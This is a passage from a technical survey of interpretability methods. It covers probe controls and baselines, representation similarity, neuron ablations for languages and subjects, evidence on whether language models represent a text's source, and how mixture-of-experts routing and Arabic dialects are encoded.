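The design used by He and colleagues is a good example to follow for the remaining checks, because each control addresses one alternative explanation. They studied when a language model learns distinctions such as singular and plural, using Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In one task, a probe used the last hidden state of a prompt like "The keys to the cabinet" to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. They used 320 prompts and kept those with the same subject noun on the same side of the split. The table lists their main controls and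 one they did not need but that matters for questions about training data.

| Control | What the investigator does | What a low score on the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels at random and refits the probe | The procedure produces accuracy by itself |
| Random features | Replaces the hidden states with random numbers of the same size | Having so many dimensions is enough |
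| Untrained network | Uses the same architecture with its initial random weights | The architecture alone makes the groups separable |
| Text-only baseline | Trains a classifier on the words or letters | Simple features of the text are enough |
| Model trained without the group | Repeats the probe on a model that never had the group in its training data | Any similar model would separate these texts |

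With shuffled labels, He and colleagues' probes stayed below 0.56 on their main tasks, where guessing gives 0.50. A real probe should be compared with its shuffled-label control rather than with theoretical chance, because the control can score well above chance. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of small networks trained to follow chains of links, shuffled-label probes reached 0.19 where chance was 1 in 16 (about 0.06). Repeating the shuffle also gives a significance test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran 200 shuffles, and from the middle layers onward the real probe beat all of them, for a p-value of about 1 in 201. If the texts come in groups, such as letters by the same author, it is better to shuffle labels between authors, because shuffling them letter by letter breaks up the groups and makes the control too easy to beat.

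A related control gives every word a fixed random label, so that "mill" might always be 1 and "lease" always 0. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that this control is useful because a probe can score highly by memorizing words. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents the distinction. Researchers call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*.

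The random-feature control stayed near chance on the singular and plural task. The probe from He and colleagues scored 0.60 on Pythia's initial, untrained weights, 0.93 after 512 steps of training and 1.00 at the end, so training made the distinction easier to decode. But on the untrained network, probing already scored 0.92 on a task involving two people and a gift, and 0.86 to 0.89 on comparisons of two numbers.

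A model with random weights still passes on a lot of information about which tokens are in the prompt and in what order. The train-test split for the number tasks was also flawed. A number in the test set could appear in a different pair in the training set, so the probe could learn a value for each number from its token. He and colleagues rightly conclude that these results don't show that the model encodes the comparison. The trained model's near-perfect accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

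The usual text-only baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give less weight to words that occur in most texts. The regression takes the place of the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five letters, and length alone, and kept whichever did best. Letter sequences are worth including. He and colleagues' classifier used only whole tokens and stayed near chance on singular and plural, because the nouns in the test set were new to it. A classifier given letters could probably have used the final "s" of "keys". Their control rules out memorized words, but subject number is still easy to get from the text.

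How much activation probes improve on word counts varies a lot. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the activation probe for one model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred probes from one model to others without new labels. Word counts were better at detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training, with an AUC of 0.981, compared with 0.932 and 0.669 for the transferred probes. They were worse at classifying sentiment, with 0.834 compared with 0.966 and 0.972, because they handle phrases like "not bad" poorly. Training-data groups that differ in vocabulary are probably more like the safety task, and groups that differ in tone are probably more like the sentiment task.

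The sensible rule in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) is to report the probe's accuracy minus the strongest baseline's. The comparison should include texts from new sources if possible. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than the activation probe on the evaluation datasets.

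Even when a probe beats word counts by a large margin, the result may not be specific to the model being probed. While the weights are fixed, the hidden states depend only on the text, so they cannot contain information about its label that the text lacks. They can only make that information easier for a simple classifier to use, and any competent language model may do the same. *From Behavior to Mechanism* tested this by probing a second model. Its main probe predicted which prompts would push a 70-billion-parameter model into an unusual kind of response, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses reached 0.72. A model without the behavior was therefore enough to get about 60% of the main probe's margin over guessing, and some of the rest may only reflect that the larger model represents the prompts better.

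A group of inputs can be perfectly separable in a model's activations without having been a group in its training data. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, gave the OPT models human-written prompts and prompts that an algorithm had optimized. One of the optimized prompts contained the string "sequelsStationrough". Others were sequences of vectors that corresponded to no tokens, so they could not have been in any training corpus. A linear classifier still distinguished the kinds of prompt at every layer.

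This is why a model trained without the group is the most useful control for claims about training. The investigator trains two models that differ only in whether their training data includes legal letters, then runs the same probe on both. If accuracy is equal, the probe's success is not evidence of whether legal letters were in the data. Training a second large model is usually too expensive, and a publicly available model with a different corpus is a poor substitute because it differs in many other ways.

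### An early comparison of models trained on different data

In their 2022 study of Amazon reviews, Zhao and colleagues trained BERT models from scratch on different data. The "experimental" model was trained on 10,000 reviews from each of five product categories, and each "control" model on only the 10,000 from one category. This is nearly the reverse of leaving a group out, and it tests how much the other four categories change the way a model processes, for example, book reviews.

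They couldn't compare the models neuron by neuron, because neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in another. Instead they used *singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA). Both models process the same held-out reviews, which gives two matrices of hidden states, $H_E$ and $H_C$, with matching rows. A singular value decomposition reduces each matrix to the fewest directions that keep 99% of its variance. Canonical correlation analysis then looks for directions $a$ and $b$ that maximize

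$$\text{corr}(H_E\, a,\; H_C\, b),$$

and continues with further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The SVCCA score is the average of the correlations. It equals 1 if one model's hidden states are a linear transformation of the other's.

Both models started from the same weights, so the score was 1 at every layer before training. During training, it fell least in the embedding layer, where each word still has a fixed vector, and most in the upper layers. After training, the scores of the first and last layers differed by 0.428 in the books comparison. Part of this gap is unrelated to domains, because each nonlinear layer weakens linear correlations. Between pairs of untrained networks with different random weights, the gap was 0.139.

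Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 10% to 200% of the standard set, and the width of the networks from 10% to 100% of BERT-base. More data lowered the similarity everywhere, perhaps because the experimental model's extra reviews came mostly from other categories. Greater width raised the similarity in the embedding layer and lowered it in the last layer. But for words specific to one category, such as "bookshelves", greater width raised the similarity in the last layer too when there was enough data. General words dominated the overall score because they were far more frequent, occurring 7,696 times on average against 75 for words specific to books.

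Zhao and colleagues concluded that larger models in effect keep a copy of the specialized models inside them. The result for category-specific words gives this some support, but they point out that a low similarity score has two possible explanations. The experimental model may handle book reviews well without storing anything specific to books, or it may be too small to store what the control model stores. With the standard amount of data, the loss fell from 4.788 in the narrowest experimental model to 2.436 in the widest, and similarity in the last layer also fell. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for that drop in similarity, since the wider models had more capacity and predicted better. It is a more plausible explanation in the embedding layer, where the narrow models had the low scores.

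Two networks can also diverge just because they are trained on different batches for different numbers of steps. Comparing two models trained on separate samples of book reviews would have shown how much similarity to expect when the domain is the same.

### Decodable, learned and used

A distinction is *decodable from the text* if a classifier without access to the model can recover it. It is *learned in training* if training made it easier to recover from the hidden states. The comparison with an untrained network tests this. It is *used* if the model's output depends on it. A distinction can be both decodable from the text and learned in training, as with singular and plural in Pythia.

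In the experiment by He and colleagues, Pythia also learned a distinction before using it. At step 512, the probe recovered whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but Pythia chose correctly between "is" and "are" only 50% of the time. By step 2,000, both figures were 100%. Similar gaps occur in trained models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer from the last layer on 73.9% of trials that the model had just answered incorrectly. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that the speaker's identity could be decoded from the upper layers of a speech-recognition model, although it accounted for very little of what those layers represented.

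Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes how Elazar and colleagues found the direction that a probe relied on, removed it from the hidden states and measured how much the model's performance changed. The removal replaces each hidden state $h$ with $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$, where $u$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. If performance falls, the model was using something in that direction. Otherwise, the same information may still be available in other directions. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. Its title suggests a remedy, to train a new probe after the removal and see whether it still succeeds.

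An ablation also needs a control, since removing anything may harm the model's performance. In one study, He and colleagues found eight features that seemed to carry the choice between "is" and "are" in the last step of the computation, where the model turns a hidden state into scores for words. Removing them cut accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487. Removing eight random features of similar size and frequency gave 0.931, and keeping only the original eight gave 0.938. This is strong evidence about that last step, but the test did not change the hidden states.

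### Subjects, languages and single neurons

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, asked whether models have separate neurons for different kinds of text. They studied all 939,008 feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. One set of domains covered academic subjects, with about a thousand test questions in quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other set was English, Spanish, Chinese and program code.

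In a pilot experiment on academic subjects, Armstrong and colleagues included the multiple-choice options in the prompts. The last token's hidden states clustered by the letter the model was about to answer, and the content of the question hardly mattered. The discussion of clustering described the same weakness of last-token states. Without the pilot, Armstrong and colleagues might have mistaken the clusters for academic subjects. They removed the options and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens.

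For each neuron $n$ and domain $d$ they computed $M_{d,n}$, the average size of the neuron's activation on that domain, ignoring its sign. The neuron's *domain share* is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}.$$

Ignoring the tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, a neuron with average activations of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its largest share is 70%, above the 60% threshold for a strong preference. A neuron with no preference would have a share of 25% in each domain. To pass the threshold, a neuron must be more than 4.5 times as active on one domain as on the average of the other three. The share doesn't depend on overall strength, so a barely active neuron with average activations of 0.007, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 would also have a largest share of 70%.

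They therefore tested the neurons by ablation. For each domain they took the 2% of neurons with the highest shares, set their activations to zero and measured the damage on every domain. They left out the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, since removing those harms everything. For languages and code, the damage was the rise in the model's average negative log-likelihood per token, minus the rise from removing the same number of random neurons:

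$$\Delta_{d' \to d} = \text{NLL}_d(\text{without } d'\text{'s neurons}) - \text{NLL}_d(\text{without random neurons}).$$

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 250,880 | 229,376 | 458,752 |
| Neurons above 60% share, subjects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons above 60% share, languages and code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average damage to the neurons' own language or code (nats) | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
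| Average damage to the others (nats) | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |

A rise of 1.82 nats in loss means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of about six. Removing the Chinese neurons from Mistral raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which cut that probability by a factor of more than 5,000, but raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. Removing just 2,293 neurons was enough to raise the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

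For academic subjects, no neuron in any of the models reached a 60% share, and 99% of neurons had a largest share of 38.8% or less. Yet a logistic probe identified the subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy. In the paper's terms, the subjects are decodable but have no detachable set of neurons. Searching for neurons specific to a training subpopulation can therefore miss a group that a probe can detect.

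The 85% is less informative. Armstrong and colleagues report no text-only baseline for it, and a classifier based on word counts would probably also separate algebra from anatomy well. All the elementary science questions came from two datasets that supplied none of the other questions, so the probe may have recognized the datasets.

The contrast between subjects and languages is also somewhat less sharp than the paper suggests. It calls the ablation damage for subjects flat, but removing a subject's neurons harmed that subject up to 2.4 times as much, on average, as it harmed the others. The paper also measured damage to subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is much coarser than the probability of every token, the measure it used for languages. The damage to subjects might look more specific if it were measured by the probabilities of tokens in biology and law texts.

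For languages, some of the pattern follows from how the neurons were chosen. If a neuron's activations in four domains are 7, 1, 1 and 1, zeroing it changes much more in the first domain than in the others. Random neurons have no such preference, so a fairer comparison would match them for activity, as He and colleagues did with their features. The lack of overlap between the sets is even weaker evidence, because a neuron can rarely have a high share of its activation in two domains, and the sets for subjects barely overlapped either. Still, selection can't easily explain a loss of 8.58 nats, so the models clearly use these neurons for Chinese.

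The neurons also affect tasks outside the category they are labelled with. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random ones, even though the problems were in English. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because there were only 150 problems and removing random neurons happened to raise Qwen's score from 30.7% to 36.0%. But the drop occurred in all three models. Neurons that are most active on one group of texts may do something useful for several groups.

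### Whether separate tokens cause separate neurons

Armstrong and colleagues attribute their results to the training data. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese adjusts weights that training on English does not. Biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and so share neurons. They conclude that separate sets of neurons form "where and only where" the data was separate at the level of tokens. But they studied three finished models and never varied the training data. Languages differ from academic subjects in grammar, script and quantity of text as well as tokens. Each language also came from a single dataset, so the "English" neurons are strictly those for one collection of Wikipedia articles.

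Other experiments isolate the effect of the tokens by cloning a language. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) describes the basic design, which duplicates the vocabulary so that the same English text can appear in either of two sets of tokens. The two versions have identical grammar, meaning and word frequencies, and differ only in their token numbers.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on two such copies of English. They planted 2,048 invented facts in the data, for example about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how often each fact appeared in each copy. They then fitted

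$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count a fact's appearances in copies $A$ and $B$, and the questions are in copy $A$. The transfer score is $100 \times \beta_B / \beta_A$, averaged over both directions. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other copy is as useful as reading it in the same one. The result was −2.6%, which is effectively zero, and a model with seven billion parameters did no better. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share 20% of their embeddings, the score rose to 8.6%, and with 50% it jumped to 82.7%.

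Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep knowledge separate, even between two copies of the same language. This makes the "where" half of Armstrong and colleagues' claim more plausible but does not confirm it, because Gaber and colleagues measured factual knowledge and did not look for neurons that respond more strongly to one copy. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) comes closer to testing the claim. It changed how much of the tokenizer's vocabulary went to each language and counted the neurons associated with the same fact in both languages. A fairer allocation increased the overlap for German, French and Arabic, but had much less effect for Chinese, Armstrong and colleagues' most dramatic case.

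The "only where" half looks too strong. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues trained 24 small bilingual models and varied which tokens the two languages shared. A model that had learned a reasoning task in English scored 42.67% on it in Spanish when the languages shared no tokens, and 74.59% under ordinary sharing. Even without shared tokens, words with similar meanings had somewhat more similar hidden states than words with different meanings, so separate tokens did not keep the languages completely apart. The ordinary vocabularies also overlapped heavily, with tokens that occurred in both languages but differed in meaning making up as much as 80% of the text. Armstrong and colleagues used other tokenizers, and a shared token may be common in one language and rare in the other, but they did not measure the overlap their explanation depends on.

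When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English equivalents during training, so that both languages used the same tokens, the transfer score rose from 0.9% to only 12.6%. Word-by-word translation is crude, but the result suggests that different tokens are one of several barriers to transfer between real languages.

The boundary may also be gradual and only look sharp because of the 60% threshold. *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* (Wang, Dai and Sui, 2024) used gradients to estimate how much each weight in Llama 2 mattered for a given text. In the early layers, similar weights mattered for different kinds of text. In the later layers, the weights that mattered were still fairly similar for two sets of English questions, but those for code differed more from both.

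A direct test would combine the cloned vocabulary with Armstrong and colleagues' measurements. Researchers could give biology texts their own copy of the English tokens, train a model on these and normally tokenized texts on other subjects, and count the neurons with a share above 60%. If token separation is the cause, this model should develop neurons specific to biology, while a second model trained on the same texts with ordinary tokens should have almost none.

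## Whether models keep track of the source of a text

A network can continually estimate whether it is processing a court opinion, even if it has no neurons reserved for court opinions. Training favors such an estimate because the source of a text affects which words are likely to come next. It is therefore plausible that models represent the source internally, but most of the evidence for this comes from their outputs rather than their activations.

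### Why prediction favors inferring the source

If a corpus mixes several sources $s$, the probability of the next token $x_t$ after the earlier tokens $x_{<t}$ is

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s p(s \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s).$$

The first factor is how probable each source is given the text so far, and the second is how that source would continue it. After each token, Bayes' rule updates the first factor:

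$$p(s \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s)\; p(s \mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

A toy corpus has equal numbers of legal and private letters, written with only two tokens, "said" and "dear". Each token in a legal letter is "said" with probability 0.8, and each token in a private letter with probability 0.1, whatever came before. The first token of an unknown letter is "said" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If it is "said", the probability that the letter is legal rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.45, or 0.89, and the probability that the second token is also "said" rises to 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.72. A model that ignored the first token would stay at 0.45 and have a higher average loss, so training pushes the weights toward making this adjustment.

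Training rewards a model for tracking the source of a text only when the sources differ in wording. If two archives hold letters with the same statistics, reading a letter does not change the probability that it came from either archive, and telling the archives apart does not improve the model's predictions. If the archives differ mainly in topic, tracking the topic is enough.

The formula also describes the predictions and not how a network computes them. In the toy language, a table with two rows gives the same second prediction (0.72 after "said", 0.23 after "dear") without representing a source at all. For long texts such a table would be enormous, whereas the evidence about the source simply adds up:

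$$\log \frac{p(\text{legal} \mid x)}{p(\text{private} \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(\text{legal})}{p(\text{private})} + \sum_i \log \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{legal})}{p(x_i \mid \text{private})}.$$

Each "said" adds 2.08 and each "dear" subtracts 1.50, so a single running total is enough for a letter of any length. A network could store that total along a direction in its hidden states, where a linear probe would find it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks do this.

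### Models with source labels built in

The earliest large models to use this formula openly had labels for their sources. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, put a code at the start of every training sequence, such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or the name of a Reddit forum. Users could then ask for text in the style of a code. They could also run the model in reverse, by computing the probability of a text $x$ under each code $c$ and ranking the codes by

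$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c).$$

Keskar and colleagues gave the code for each source the same prior $p(c)$, because using each source's true share of the training data gave too much weight to large sources. The sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." ranked closest to forums on legal advice, personal finance and frugal living. The ranking could change with punctuation. For "Global warming is a lie" the top-ranked source was a forum for simple explanations, but adding a full stop put a forum for unpopular opinions first and one for conspiracy theories second. The method, which they called source attribution, measures how closely a text resembles each source. It doesn't check whether a statement is true or trace an output to particular documents.

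In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained a model, DEMix, in which each layer has eight feed-forward parts, or *experts*, one for each source of training text. A training text passes only through the experts for its own source. To estimate where a new text came from, they computed its probability under each set of experts and applied Bayes' rule. The estimate for Reddit text was about 80% Reddit, 11% WebText (a collection of web pages) and 8% RealNews (news articles), which they took as a sign that the sources overlap.

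Both methods use output probabilities rather than activations, and both need labels that the developers supplied in training. They show that the mixture formula works for scoring sources, but not that an ordinary model contains a source variable.

A comparison in the DEMix study is more informative about ordinary models. Gururangan and colleagues trained standard networks with and without a token naming the source at the start of each sequence, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The token lowered perplexity from 19.9 to 19.2 in the smallest network and from 13.6 to 13.4 in the largest, but did not help at the two sizes in between. The source surely matters for prediction when the sources include court opinions and Reddit comments, so the larger networks had probably inferred most of the label's information from the text, in some form.

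### Reliable and unreliable sources

Sources also differ in accuracy, and a model that separated them could learn more from the better ones. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of them, the data also contained descriptions that named no outlet and agreed with one of the two. An outlet's reliability was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

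| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The model clearly followed the more reliable outlet. In the last row the two outlets were equally reliable, so the slight lean toward TechNews must have another cause, perhaps the outlet's name or chance. The test covered only recall of the descriptions. Berglund and colleagues also tried to get the model to act as the chatbots, but the early results were inconclusive.

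In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) used source tags with no meaning of their own. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the source tag and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases, which agreed with the definitions that had one tag and contradicted those that had the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the tag that had marked accurate definitions.

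All of the new definitions were correct, so the tag must have changed how much the model learned from them. This is stronger evidence than the chatbot experiment, because earlier training on a source affected how much the model later learned from it. But the effect was small. On one test, the model did even better with definitions whose tag it had never seen than with those that had the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

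A source marker can also protect useful facts from being crowded out. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, of people who appeared 100 times each. The rest came from junk biographies, of people drawn from a pool of 100 million whom the model almost never saw twice. The junk cut the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with a special token, the capacity fell only by half.

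Both groups of biographies used the same sentence templates, so the model could not tell them apart by style. The token marked a difference that the model had not distinguished well without it. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which web domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize them. Their experiment supports this only for sources that carry a marker. In all three studies, the marker was part of the text, so a model could respond to it without inferring a source from style.

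### Training with web addresses

More recent work adds real source labels to ordinary pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for standard training on the same 160 billion tokens. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

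Replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so the model did not need to understand the addresses, only to use them to tell which documents belonged together. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, so grouping by topic was about as useful as grouping by source. The benefit is therefore not evidence for a source variable in particular. Gao and colleagues say they do not understand the mechanism.

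The addresses also changed the finished model's behavior. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% after "www.factmonster.com", a trivia site, and 53.6% after "boards.4chan.org", an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as "www.factquizmaster.com" also had an effect. No training documents came from these sites, so the model must have been responding to the kind of text an address suggests. Starting the prompt with "en.wikipedia.org" made even the standard model's output less toxic, so the words in an address can evidently steer the style of a model trained without addresses in front of its documents.

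If the source label comes after the text instead of before it, the model can learn to predict the source from the text. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested both positions with full web addresses in *Beyond URLs*. Putting the address before the text raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 46.7% to 47.7%, while putting it after the text gave 46.8%. Training the model to predict the source did little for its general ability, perhaps because the model already extracted whatever information about the source was useful.

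Fan and colleagues also put the same five blank tokens in front of almost every training sequence. Because these tokens were always the same, they carried no information, but the average still rose to 47.1%. The model's attention to each token came to differ between documents of high, medium and low quality, but not clearly by topic or format. This attention pattern is an internal variable that nobody labeled, but it tracks quality rather than source.

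### Reading the source from activations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a source label was present in the activations. After the first stage of fine-tuning, they asked the model questions about the aliases and trained a linear probe to predict which tag had introduced each one. The probe did no better than guessing. When they changed the word order in the definitions to alias, tag, entity, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", the probe succeeded. The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag in both cases, whether or not the probe could read the tag.

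This is probably because the two orders train the model to predict different things. The model is trained to predict the tag from the alias when the tag follows it, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", but not when the tag comes first, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". A tag that comes first can still affect how a definition changes the weights without leaving a label in the model. Consistent with this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were more aligned with those of the matching questions. A failed linear probe does not rule out a label stored in a nonlinear form, but it is a good reason not to infer a readable label from behavior alone.

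That label concerns where the model learned a fact, while the mixture formula concerns the kind of text the model is processing now. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, probed for the kind of text using artificial languages. They generated strings from 32 grammars that used the same symbols and differed only in the rules for combining them. This comes close to holding topic fixed, since the strings have no topic. They trained some models with labels for the grammar in front of half of the strings, and others with no labels. They then used linear probes to try to recover the grammar from hidden states when no label was present.

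After only five symbols, the probes did much better on the model trained without labels than on models trained with detailed labels, where they were near chance. By 50 or 100 symbols, most of the gap had disappeared. Both kinds of model processed the same strings, so the gap must come from training. Supplying the label during training apparently reduces the pressure on the model to learn to infer it.

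This affected what the models wrote. Given five symbols to continue, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical string 81% of the time, and the model trained with full labels never did. But at about the same point in the string, their average losses on the next symbol were almost identical, at 0.8867 and 0.8866. Two models can therefore predict almost equally well while differing greatly in how readable the source is, so the mixture argument alone is not enough to determine what the activations contain.

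Real text is harder to control. Fan and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on the first 100 tokens of documents to predict their topic, their quality, and which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written them. The model trained without metadata scored lowest on all three. This differs from the result with grammars, though there the gaps between models had mostly closed by 100 symbols. None of the probes was trained to predict the source itself. In the authorship test, every article came from the same newspaper, so the source didn't vary, and some journalists may be recognizable by their subjects.

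Few studies seem to have probed for the source of natural text while holding topic fixed. The five sources that Aharoni and Goldberg clustered differed greatly in topic, so their result doesn't show whether models represent source separately from topic. A better test would use accounts of the same events from a news agency, a tabloid and a forum, with bylines and standard phrases removed. A classifier that counts words would probably still do well, because house styles differ in word choice.

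The models that Gao and colleagues trained could be used to avoid this problem. A researcher could put either a Wikipedia or a 4chan address in front of the same paragraph and record the hidden states of the paragraph's own tokens. If a probe trained on ordinary documents without addresses could tell the two versions apart, the model would be representing source in the same way whether it came from the style or the label. So far, there is good evidence that behavior depends on source labels, but only weak evidence for a general source variable in the activations of ordinary language models.

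### Experts and domains

Some models contain a component that already sorts their hidden states. A *mixture-of-experts* model has several feed-forward networks in a layer and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DEMix assigned texts to experts by source, but most such models learn the assignment. The router multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ and turns the result into a probability for each expert,

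$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big((W_r x)_i\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((W_r x)_j\big)}.$$

The router is in effect a linear probe trained along with the rest of the model. If the experts corresponded to sources, anyone who could see which experts were used for a text could identify its source.

Single experts do not seem to work this way. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when each expert would be active, and grouped the features' descriptions by meaning. An expert devoted to one domain should have all 20 in one group. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random. Experts are somewhat coherent but cover many unrelated things. Each expert also received text from the Pile's sources in roughly the same proportions as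 in the whole corpus.

Training may be part of the cause. Developers usually penalize uneven use of the experts so that a few don't process most of the tokens. A small training batch may contain only a few domains, so spreading its tokens evenly means sending tokens from one domain to many experts. Lasy and colleagues give this as one of two theoretical reasons for what they found. The other is that unrelated features can share an expert with little interference because they are rarely active together.

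Many tokens also belong to no particular domain. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) used eight language editions of Wikipedia, chosen for their different scripts, as an easy case, but a classifier that assigned single tokens to languages was right only 79% of the time. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages.

The pattern over a whole text is more informative. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on a family of Russian-language models, measured how often each expert in each layer was active in a text, relative to the text's length. These frequencies formed clusters for sports, cooking, biology and programming. Each expert could still cover many things, just as word counts can identify a recipe even though "butter" and "minutes" also occur in other texts.

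*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) also found that, for every domain and layer it examined, some experts held more than their share of the neurons specific to that domain. An expert with extra neurons for medicine can still process much else. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes what should count as a domain as an open question for language models. The GigaChat clusters are topics, and a router that separates cooking from biology may still route a newspaper recipe and a forum recipe the same way.

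## How registers and dialects are represented

A register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation, while a *dialect* is one used by a particular group of speakers. A Glasgow solicitor writes a contract in one register and a text message in another, but may use Scottish words in both. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a register by its mode (such as written, spoken or online) and its setting, which includes the participants and the topic. Registers are hard to study because they are tied to subject matter. People rarely discuss leases in slang, for example. Dialects are similarly tied to places, so a classifier may recognize Moroccan Arabic by the names of Moroccan towns.

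Parallel sentences remove most of this difficulty. A parallel corpus contains several versions of each sentence with the same meaning, such as a request for a hotel room in the Arabic of Cairo, Rabat and Beirut. The versions share a topic, so any difference between the hidden states must come from wording, spelling and grammar, or from the habits of the people who wrote each version. A classifier that counts words can still tell the versions apart, so a text-only baseline remains necessary. Because these sentences are commissioned as test material, researchers can use them to study how a model processes a dialect, but not to learn how much of that dialect was in the training data.

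### Twenty-six varieties of Arabic

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the language of news and official documents, while people speak a local dialect at home. MSA and a dialect therefore differ partly in register. Language models often answer in MSA even when the user writes in dialect, possibly because they internally convert dialect into MSA, which is far more common in their training data.

In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested whether hidden states distinguish varieties of Arabic, using travel sentences in MSA and 25 city dialects. They ran 400 sentences per variety through two multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM, and clustered the hidden states of single tokens at each layer with Gaussian mixtures. The normalized mutual information between clusters and varieties averaged about 0.1 in mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM, well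 below what the same method gave for distinct languages. A linear probe identified the variety of 15% to 25% of tokens, compared with 3.84% for guessing.

The low NMI is compatible with the probe's above-chance accuracy. If a classifier got 25% of tokens right and spread its errors evenly over the other 25 varieties, its NMI would be only about 0.09. Several varieties also share many words, so no method could label every token correctly. The strongest confusions were between neighboring cities, such as Rabat and Fes, or Tunis and Sfax.

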